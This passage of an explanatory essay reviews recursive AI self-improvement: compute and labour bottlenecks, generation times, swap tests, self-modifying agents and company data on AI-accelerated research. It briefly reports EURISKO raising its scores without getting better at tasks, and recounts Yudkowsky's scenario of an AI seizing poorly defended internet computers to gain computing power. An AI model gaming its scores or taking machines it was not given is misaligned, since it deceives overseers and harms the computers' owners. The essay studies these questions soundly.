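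This kind of bottleneck can stop a loop that sustains itself at first. In the earlier case, with a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, the loop elasticity was 1.2 when AI did all the research. If AI does only 80% of it, a 1% gain in efficiency raises total research effort by 0.8%, and the loop elasticity is 1.06, still above the threshold of 1. But as AI gets faster, its part takes up a smaller share of the total time. Once that part is ten times as fast, it accounts for 8 of the 28 days. Another 1% gain then raises research effort by less than 0.3%, and the loop elasticity is 0.7. The elasticity already falls below 1 when AI's part is about 1.6 times as fast as at the start.

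Forecasts of rapid acceleration therefore depend heavily on assumptions about bottlenecks. GovAI calculates, from central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9, that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. This holds only if the ratio stays that high and no other bottleneck emerges. A smaller speed-up is little evidence about either condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that AI had probably already doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress, which is compatible with either a fivefold ceiling on the speed-up or no ceiling.

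If AI learns to do half of the remaining 20% of the work, the maximum speed-up rises from 5 to 10. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models gains in efficiency and capability separately. Gains in efficiency let the same chips do more AI research, but the tasks that only people can do limit the benefit. Gains in capability let AI take over some of those tasks, but a fixed stock of chips then has to cover more tasks. A loop with both kinds of progress can go further than a loop with only one.

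### Substitutes and complements

In real research, doing more of the fast work can sometimes make up for a shortage of the slow work, which Amdahl's law doesn't allow for. For example, a company short of chips for experiments might have its AI researchers think harder about which experiments to run. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can readily replace the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other.

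The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, a common formula for total research effort is

effort = (0.2 × K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.8 × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights of 0.2 and 0.8 are only an example. At a σ of exactly 1 the formula becomes K^0.2 × L^0.8. Suppose that K stays fixed while AI multiplies the labour:

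| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 40 times | no limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | 7.5 times | 67 times | no limit |

The first row reproduces the opening example. With ten times the labour, the three rows differ little, so a company in the early stages of automation could easily misjudge which row describes it.

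In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what each case means for explosive growth when AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. If labour and computing power are substitutes, the usual condition applies, and λ must exceed β. At a σ of 1, only labour's share of λ counts, so 0.8 × λ must exceed β with the weights given above. If they are complements, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, since a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without AI.

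### What AI companies' spending suggests

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a 1% fall in that relative price leads companies to use more than 1% more computing power per employee, the two inputs are substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

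They then measured computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

The two results differ because calculations got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Companies bought far more calculations per employee as the price fell, as one would expect if computing power can replace labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if they couldn't do without those experiments.

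Neither estimate is secure, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant. If it changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because they in effect assumed that the number of large experiments never changed.

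The first estimate has problems too. If it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed it, but it did. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in another way, σ fell to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means that computing power and research labor are complements rather than substitutes. Their study is therefore less useful for its estimates than for showing that someone has to measure whether useful experiments must grow along with the models.

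### Getting more from small experiments

People who expect AI to get around a shortage of computing power argue that better researchers need fewer and smaller experiments. If a company can predict how a change will work in its largest model from a test a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to some extent, and GovAI thinks more research could plausibly improve these methods.

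This reply works only if methods of extrapolating from small tests keep improving. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate raises the number of useful experiments once but does not change the conditions for an explosion. Shrinking tests from a thousandth of full size to a ten-thousandth would have the same effect as having ten times as many chips for experiments. But the next tenfold reduction might be harder, and at some size an AI model is too small for researchers to learn much from it.

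Some improvements may also be hard to see in small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency in the main phase of training rose about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A company that tested ideas only at small scale could miss some of its best ones. A shortage of chips for training would then slow progress too, because no models would be large enough to get the full benefit of better algorithms.

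A company can move chips between running AI systems that do research and running experiments to find the best balance, but if it already gives half its chips to experiments, it can at most double that amount. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) records computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Some of the researchers saw the shortage as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

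### Human judgement and data

Both optimists and sceptics in those interviews often expected AI to find coming up with research ideas harder than carrying them out. Many pointed to a lack of creativity, but two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already generate many ideas. If those two are right, an AI that proposes ten times as many experiments could make the bottleneck worse by giving people more proposals to judge.

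A researcher who picks the one promising idea out of ten saves the computing power the other nine would have used, so AI with good judgement would ease the shortage of computing power as well as the shortage of judgement. GovAI reports that AI systems are already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. There is no fundamental reason why people must keep making these choices, but GovAI found no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

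Data may also run short. GovAI cites a projection that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI systems that are more capable than they are. Training on automatically marked answers avoids this problem in mathematics and programming. The same method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training procedure and see whether it helps. In biology, though, checking an answer may mean waiting for an experiment on living cells.

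Researchers disagree about how much of past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most improvements in algorithms let models learn more from existing data, which would ease the data shortage, and another that most of the progress credited to algorithms came from data. Some gains from data happen only once. For example, after a company has filtered the poor material out of its text, it can't get the same benefit by filtering again. Companies can more easily keep adding new practice problems, which AI already helps to write.

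### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

Even with more chips and better judgement, each round of the loop would take some time, which Ord calls the generation time. The earlier case in which efficiency became infinite after 46 months left this out, because the equation treated progress as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. Ord examined what happens when a gain helps only after a round has finished. His result follows in four steps, where A is the level of capability and starts at 1.

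1. **Continuous progress.** Suppose that the rate of progress equals A², with time measured in units of six months. The equation then makes A infinite after six months.
2. **Progress in rounds.** Now let the gain of A² arrive only at the end of each six-month round. A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after two and a half years. It eventually outpaces every exponential, but it is finite on every date, because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each adds a finite amount.
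3. **Shorter rounds.** To become infinite by some date, A needs infinitely many rounds before that date. Rounds of 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on would all fit into a year. Rounds of 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months (six months divided by the number of the round) also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, and their total grows without limit. Ord calls the requirement of a finite total the Zeno condition, because the Greek philosopher's paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
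4. **The size of the gains.** If the rounds meet the Zeno condition, even adding 1 to A each time makes it infinite. The gains may even shrink, provided that their sum has no upper limit. If the rounds don't meet the condition, no gains are large enough.

The third step matters most in practice, because generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Ord therefore expects any explosive growth to be faster than exponential for a while without heading for infinity. Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose that each generation doubles capability and that AI cuts the generation time from six months to a minimum of one month. Capability at first quadruples every year, then grows faster as generations get shorter, until the rate settles at about 4,000-fold a year. Eventually capability approaches some ceiling and growth flattens out. If later generations brought larger percentage gains,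 growth would keep accelerating even at one month per generation.

Ord's result also affects how to read the data. An index of AI capability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would not reach infinity in a finite time, even if the pattern continued forever, though many people would conclude that it was going to. A loop elasticity above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion, but Ord shows that no finite stretch of data can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

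### What sets the generation time

The loops in AI development take anywhere from seconds to decades. An AI agent can quickly rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Improving the main training procedure takes months, because somebody has to train a new model with it. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method for printing the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains soon, because redesigning the scaffold doesn't change the model itself.

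Training runs are probably the most important delay in software. They can take three months or more, according to GovAI. Suppose a company needs nine months to prepare a new model and three to train it. If AI makes the preparation ten times faster, the total time per model falls from 12 months to 3.9, and speeding up preparation further can't bring it below three.

To go lower, the company has to shorten the training run. With algorithms that are twice as efficient, it can train either an equally capable model in half the time or a more capable one in the same time. It can also avoid repeating the main run by training an existing model further. GovAI says it is unclear how far these methods can go. A government could set a minimum time on purpose, for example by requiring a pause or safety tests before each new generation.

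### Software, chip design and chip production

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought distinguished three types of intelligence explosion. In the first, AI improves only software. In the second it also improves chip technology, and in the third it also expands chip production. Each added loop is slower than the one before but removes a limit that might have stopped the explosion.

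The software loop is the fastest because a company can put a better model to work almost immediately. It is also the easiest to block because it relies on existing chips. The loop slows down if experiments and labour are strong complements, or if algorithms approach the best those chips can support.

Better chip designs add computing power, which helps with experiments, training and the running of AI researchers. But a design doesn't help until a factory makes the chips and someone installs them. Designs that existing factories can make take less time than new manufacturing methods, which also need new machines. Even then, factory output limits the supply of better chips.

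When AI helps build more factories, machines and power stations, that limit also eases. Construction takes years, but growth can continue after chip designers run out of improvements, as long as there is enough energy and material. If the software loop stalled for lack of computing power, the two hardware loops could restart it later. GovAI cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate.

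The slower loops are less vulnerable to technical shortages but may be more vulnerable to political opposition. A company can improve its algorithms without anyone outside noticing, whereas factories and data centres need land, electricity and permits. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The hardware loops also need a great deal of money, and AI companies have so far raised most of theirs from investors who expect future profits. If the wider economy didn't grow fast enough to cover the costs, the expansion would slow regardless of technical progress.

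### Rapid progress at narrow tasks

AI progress might also accelerate in only some kinds of work, since the software loop needs only the ability to improve AI, as Chalmers's argument implies. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate than broad ones. Progress would probably be fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check easily, such as programming, games and much of mathematics. AI companies' training costs could then fall sharply while little changed in hospitals and building firms.

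Narrow ability could also limit the loop to a growth spurt of the kind described earlier. Checking whether a program runs faster takes little time or computing power, so AI may be particularly good at speeding up kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. But if the kernels already use half of the chip's capacity, they can get at most twice as fast. A new model design might bring far larger gains, but testing it would take much more of both.

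Some measures of progress would not show this. METR's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. A system that became perfectly reliable at the kind of tasks METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but Ord points out that it might still be worse than people at learning on the job or at anything else the tasks don't cover.

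But narrow progress can lead to broad progress. An AI that only optimises training might discover how models could learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while in use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the gains could spread this way, because such a model could pick up skills in fields where data are scarce and no automatic test exists.

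## Testing claims against experiments and company data

Researchers have built dozens of AI systems that change themselves, and most of the published results report that the system ran for some hours or days and its test score went up. A higher score shows that the system improved, but not that it got better at improving, which the argument for acceleration requires. Yudkowsky's compiler also got faster by rewriting its own code, but in the simplest version its k was zero.

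### What a decisive test looks like

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe an experiment that can tell a better system from a better improver. They call it a swap test. With repetitions, it goes like this:

1. Take an original system and the version that came out of its self-improvement.
2. Give each of them an identical copy of a third system and the same budget, and let each improve its copy.
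3. Score the two copies on hidden tasks that neither improver could use while it was working.
4. Run the comparison several times, because one lucky change can decide a single run.
5. Repeat it with later versions to see whether the advantage grows.

The identical starting point matters because some systems are easier to improve than others. Suppose any improver could raise system A's score by 10 points and system B's by 80, because B has an obvious fault. If an old improver worked on A and a new one worked on B, the new one would seem much better, even though swapping them would change nothing. In an ordinary self-improvement run, the improver and the system it works on change together, so collecting more data from the same run doesn't help separate their effects. Differences between starting systems can also hide real progress, since gains may shrink near the top of a test while the improver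 is still getting better.

Hidden tasks guard against mistaking luck for improvement. If an improver proposes 99 changes and none of them helps, some will still beat the best score so far, because test scores vary a little by chance, and the improver will keep them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that it would keep about four on average, and that the final score would be about 2.5 standard deviations of the random error above the starting score. The expected gain on fresh tasks is zero. Some self-improving systems, such as EURISKO, have also learned to raise their scores without getting better at the task.

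*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) formally defines a better improver as one that makes the same further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The definition measures each gain from the system's own starting point. Otherwise, a system that already scores 60% would seem to be a better improver than one at 40%, simply because it needs a smaller gain to reach 65%.

Few researchers run the full test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as RSI. Twenty-six of those 90 claimed to have produced a better improver, and 23 of the 26 made some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points on equal budgets. The later improver won in three of the four, and the fourth study had mixed results. Only 20 of the 90 studies ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the outcomes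 independently.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. They started with a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent read the logs of its failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its own program. If the new agent could still edit code, it went into an archive from which the system chose the next agent to modify. The system favored high scorers but could choose any agent in the archive. This helped, because twice on the path to the best agent a new version scored worse than its parent.

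After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing existing software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had learned, for example, to view part of a file instead of the whole, and to make several attempts and pick the best. The changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model not used in the run, which solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original agent's program and 59.5% with the improved one.

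For comparison, Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original agent making all the changes, so that the improver stayed the same. The gains soon levelled off. Letting the improver change seems to have helped, but this is weaker evidence than a swap test, because the two improvers were soon working on different agents. They also assumed that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. This is reasonable because modifying the agent is a coding task, but fixing a fault that someone has already described is easier than working out what an agent lacks. They had also deliberately kept the first agent simple, which left plenty of easy improvements to find.

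Weco AI, a company that sells a research agent, applied the same idea to research skill. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, AIDE², which has two levels. At the lower level, a research agent receives some code, a measurable goal and a fixed sum of money, and tries to improve the code. At the upper level, another agent rewrites the research agent's program and keeps the new version only if its solutions score better on data the research agent never sees. In eight days without human help, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's production agent, which people had spent two years developing.

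The seven kept rewrites are weak evidence by themselves. Ninety-nine useless changes would produce about four apparent improvements by chance, and two more runs of AIDE² kept only two and four rewrites. Four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the run provide better evidence. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all of them, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any it had worked on before. But an agent from about halfway through the run did better than the final one on two of the four, so progress wasn't steady.

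Much of the gain probably came from cutting waste. The first agent always built on its best solution so far and reread its entire history at every step. The final agent keeps several strategies going and reads a short summary, so its typical prompts are 7 to 50 times shorter. Since the budget is in dollars, shorter prompts allow more attempts. This does make research more efficient, but most of the gain can happen only once.

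Weco's production agent also made every rewrite during the eight days. The improved agents never acted as improvers, so the run shows only that a fixed improver can keep finding improvements for a while. To see whether a new agent would be a better improver, Srikanth and colleagues ran a version of the swap test, which they call an ignition test. They had the halfway agent and the production agent each improve the same starting agent in three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the halfway agent as the improver and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs with the halfway agent got close to their final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, which might mean that it improves things faster, but the runs varied too much to tell. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that doing enough further runs to settle it would be prohibitively expensive.

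The test was demanding because it compared the new agent against a professional product rather than the simple agent the run started with. A true tie would mean that a loop had taken about four days to produce an improver as good as one that took people two years. It would not mean acceleration, since the next round would go no faster than the last.

### A model that edits its own parameters

Both of these systems changed the software around a language model but not the model itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an open model with 27 billion parameters change those parameters. They gave the model its graded answers on maths problems and a limited number of trial runs. They blocked the usual training methods, so it had to examine itself and decide which parameters to change.

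The model's main fault was that it often failed to stop. Many of its answers ran until they hit the length limit, and one repeated the same sentence 549 times. In one session, the model compared its internal activity during answers that finished and answers that didn't, looking for a difference it could weaken. It dropped its first edits because they made things worse. It then made a very small change near the start of the network, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

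Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions in which the model had to check its edit on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit it. It submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. It raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems, and fewer answers ran out of space. The gain seems to have come largely from letting the model finish reasoning it could already do. In the earlier session, before it changed anything, 96% of the answers it finished were correct.

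The ability may depend on size. Given the same task and tools, a model with 2 billion parameters made no edit, a 4-billion model broke itself in testing and withdrew, and a 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 4-billion and 9-billion models mostly added random noise to their parameters, whereas the 27-billion model measured something first and acted on its test results. All the models belong to one family, and each had only a session or two on the shared version of the task, so the trend is suggestive at best.

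This experiment is closer than the others to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that installs a better memory in itself. But every session started from the original parameters, so the same model made the first edit and the eighth, and the results can't show whether an edited model is a better editor. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a design in which, if an edit helps on problems the model hasn't seen, the edited model makes the next edit. A swap test could then compare an early editor with a late one.

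### A better improver with shrinking gains

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, did measure a better improver. Their system improves a model by generating training data, editing the software around the model and training the model further. A scheduler decides which of these to do next and can rewrite the rules each one uses to propose changes. After every full round, another component revises the scheduler. One open language model fills all these roles, so the ideas can't come from a stronger model.

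The first round raised the model's average score by 10.9 points across four benchmarks, two in coding and one each in science and mathematics. Tan and colleagues then ran a proper swap test. They made two copies of the improved system and had the original improver work on one and the revised improver on the other, with equal budgets and hidden tests. Averaged over five runs, the original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2, almost 50% more.

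The experiment has two gaps. Tan and colleagues counted the work of revising the improver separately, so the equal budgets leave it out. A company deciding whether to invest in a better improver would have to include that work. They also compared the two improvers directly only in the second round. From then on, the improvers were working on different systems.

The later rounds show why a better improver isn't enough for acceleration. Between the second and fifth rounds, the gain per round fell from 7.2 points to 1.4 with the revised improver and from 4.9 to 0.7 with the original. The total gains after five rounds were 26.2 and 20.7 points respectively. The revisions made every round more productive and delayed the levelling-off by one round, but each round still achieved less than the one before. In terms of Jones's equation, the remaining improvements seem to have got harder faster than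 the improver got better.

Some of the decline may come from the tests, because no score can exceed 100%. Another of their experiments helps check this. Six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each spent three rounds improving the software around them for a coding benchmark. Their average score rose from 80.0% to 91.3%, with successive gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The first round removed about 37% of the remaining failures, the second 22% and the third 12%. The gains therefore shrank even relative to the number of tasks left to solve, presumably because the models fixed the easier failures first.

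These ratios aren't estimates of k, because every round received a fresh budget and would have produced some progress even if earlier gains had contributed nothing. But the ratios are hard to reconcile with the idea that a loop of this kind is close to running away.

Other work has found the same pattern. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), the first improved version of a system typically accounted for about three quarters of the total gain on all five benchmarks, and later rounds of feedback added the rest. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because their loop mostly rearranges abilities the model already has. It can make a model check its work more reliably, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

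That reason also limits what the experiments can predict about AI companies. A company that trains a new model adds data, computing power and ideas that a small loop around an existing model doesn't have. The experiments also concentrate on work that is easy to score. Of the 45 self-improving systems that Tan and colleagues surveyed, 69% had a loop that aimed at a target a computer could check. A loop in a field with slower or less reliable feedback might stall sooner.

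### Code output at Anthropic

AI companies run the whole loop, including the training of new models, but they don't usually publish controlled comparisons, and they choose which figures to release. The best-known figure is Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure for OpenAI in April, and that Anthropic's share had been below 5% before it released a preview of Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025.

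An 80% share measures how much of one task AI has taken over, and it could be that high even if the work were no faster. The eightfold increase measures output, but it gives every line of code equal weight, and Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them only four times as productive. Even if the extra lines were as useful as the old ones, an eightfold gain over the same 16 capability points would be about 14% per point, just below the 15% threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

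Anthropic's figures on difficulty are more informative. The company had a language model sort coding problems into four classes and then reported how often Claude Code solved each kind:

| Type of problem | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 80% | about 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | under 40% | over 80% |
| Open-ended | under 20% | 76% |

The biggest rise was in open-ended problems, where neither the solution nor the standard of success is clear at the start. If the rise is real, it counts against Salvaggio's suggestion that AI may be improving mainly at work a computer can mark. But when the standard is unclear, the result depends heavily on who judges whether an attempt succeeded. Anthropic also selected the problems and had an AI classify them.

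None of this shows how much the earlier Claude contributed to the later one. Claude could have improved just as much between September and May if people had done all the work and used more chips. To show recursion, Anthropic would have to estimate how much later the May model would have arrived without the September model's help.

Anthropic's planned share sale gave it a reason to present these figures favourably. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing" in the report, along with a lot of sincere belief. But Anthropic also said that full recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable".

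### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Code counts don't show how much faster Anthropic is progressing or how much of the difference is due to AI. METR estimated both in an assessment published in November 2026. Salvaggio reports that, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty".

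Suppose the shares can simply be added. At the old pace, Anthropic would have made one year's progress. It made two, with AI accounting for 0.8 of the extra year and other causes for 0.2. Without AI it would have made 1.2 years' progress, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is a very large effect on a whole company's progress, but far smaller than an eightfold rise in code. We would expect such a gap if much of the code contributes little to the next model, or if experiments and judgement limit the pace of the work.

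Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors copy Anthropic's techniques. METR saw that evidence, so its estimate deserves more weight than a company's own announcement, but outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%. Salvaggio describes METR as an independent organisation with close ties to the industry, and complains that it doesn't say what kinds of tests it used. If most of them had answers that could be checked automatically, the doubling may not apply to other abilities.

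The assessment is good evidence that AI is helping Anthropic improve AI faster. That is enough for RSI in the inclusive sense, but it doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. If Anthropic again makes two years' progress in the following year, AI will have given it a lasting boost but no further acceleration. If it makes four years' progress while its staff and chips grow no faster than before, the case for a self-sustaining loop becomes much stronger.

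Some readers have already drawn the stronger conclusion. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Salvaggio cites this prediction as an example of the expectations that METR's report has encouraged. The first part will soon be easy to check, and it could come true without an explosion if experiments are the main bottleneck.

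### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a longer data series, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the main phase of training. METR analysed the record the same month in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

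This is surprising because of scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between loss and the amount of data and computing power used in training. Under the standard laws, each further reduction in loss takes more computing power than the last, which would suggest a slowdown. Loss is also harder to improve artificially than a benchmark score, because a company can't just train the model on the type of question that the test uses most.

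However, OpenAI chose what to publish, and the text being predicted was its own code. Models may have improved faster at predicting code than at anything else. The figure of seven also can't be compared with METR's figure of two for Anthropic, because the first describes prediction errors and the second describes benchmark scores. A given improvement in one needn't correspond to the same improvement in the other.

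The acceleration could have several causes, including more chips, better data, and ideas from people or AI, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed. The fast period is also less than a year long, so it could be a temporary speedup from one or two discoveries. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it didn't think the avalanche had begun. To connect the falling loss with recursion, OpenAI would have to say which improvements AI had found and how much the loss would have fallen without them.

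### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI also has a measure aimed directly at the ability to improve AI. Its tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up kernels, improving training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported scores of 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language guide to RSI.

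This figure is the closest of the company figures to a swap test because it compares two generations of AI on the work of improving AI. But OpenAI designed the index and tested its own models, and it hasn't published the full set of tasks or the formula for combining them. As Huxiu notes, 57.9% is therefore not a pass rate, and it doesn't mean the company is more than halfway to RSI. The index could rise by the same amount after a large gain in speeding up kernels and a small one in choosing experiments, or after the reverse, but the implications for future progress would be very different.

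The index also can't show why GPT-5.6 is better at research. It may be better because GPT-5.5 helped build it, or because people used more computing power on it. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues the cause was clear, because the system had revised its own improver. OpenAI could make its index more useful by publishing the scores for each type of task and estimating how much of the 16-point rise came from GPT-5.5's own work.

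### What AI researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, including the 11 who raised computing power as a possible limit. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of these results appeared. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

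Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at writing code, then takes over parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. One academic expected that people would by then be the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them. The forecasts diverged beyond that point, which one company researcher compared to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that nobody can see past.

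The researchers disagreed about when this would happen and how fast, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers may know about results that academics haven't seen. They may also have adopted their employers' expectations, or joined those companies because they already held such views. The interviews don't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

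The 20 out of 25 participants also can't be taken to represent 80% of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them because they had written on subjects such as recursive self-improvement or because another participant had recommended them. Researchers who find the idea silly probably had less reason to accept. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process that produces exponential growth. In the model with AI labour, exponential growth requires a loop elasticity of exactly 1, so someone could expect an explosion in this sense without expecting the growth rate to keep rising.

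The early part of the forecast has held up well. One participant imagined a tool like Claude Code that would make coding about five times as fast, and the next year Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. The participants' final stage, in which AI runs the whole research cycle, is still a forecast.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release AI that could greatly speed up research, ten expected companies to keep it for their own use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government. Those who expected private use mostly cited competition and the shortage of chips, since a company that sells access to its best model has less computing power left for research. Those who expected release thought companies would need the revenue to satisfy investors. Almost all participants favoured measures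 to make the companies' work more transparent, but they were split on whether governments should set limits that AI developers must not cross.

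## Predicting an abrupt or a gradual takeoff

If AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast in 2026, as the November assessment implies, a takeoff could still be gradual or abrupt. The speed-up could grow visibly over years, to three times and then ten. Or it could stay modest until one more improvement let AI do the research without people, and the rest of the takeoff could then happen in weeks. Yudkowsky argued for an abrupt takeoff in 2008, and much of the later debate about takeoff speed responds to his argument or revises it.

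### Flatline or explode

Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours. He explained the mechanism with the example of a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total interest received grows in a straight line ($10, $20, $30). If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the interest earns interest. In general terms, y = f(t), where the level reached depends only on time, becomes dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. For the bond, y = m × t becomes dy/dt = m × y, which is exponential growth.

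Yudkowsky then applied this to the history of thinking. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection acted on brains with roughly constant strength, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace. Over the last ten thousand years, brains hardly changed, but knowledge grew roughly exponentially because discoveries help people make further discoveries. A self-improving AI would combine the two processes, since its discoveries would improve the mind that makes them. Yudkowsky thought that such a feedback loop "should either flatline or blow up". Optimising compilers and EURISKO had flatlined. An AI would improve itself at a pace that people would call gradual only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he considered very unlikely.

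Yudkowsky's evidence was that natural selection kept finding better brains without needing exponentially more time, an early version of an argument he made again in 2013. He added that a human brain doesn't seem to need anything like a thousand times as many genes as a chimpanzee brain, and that its prefrontal cortex is only about six times as large as expected for a primate of human size. He admitted that returns might diminish for an intelligent designer even though they hadn't for blind selection, or that the curves might change completely beyond the human level.

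He also thought a loop that had almost stalled could restart. For example, an AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already planned. It could then take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent computers legally, and end up with ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this made its work only ten times as fast, the fifty years would become five, and each later improvement would also run on all the new machines. An AI at one of the AI companies of 2026 would have less extra computing power to gain, because these companies already use as many chips as they can get.

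### What the argument assumes

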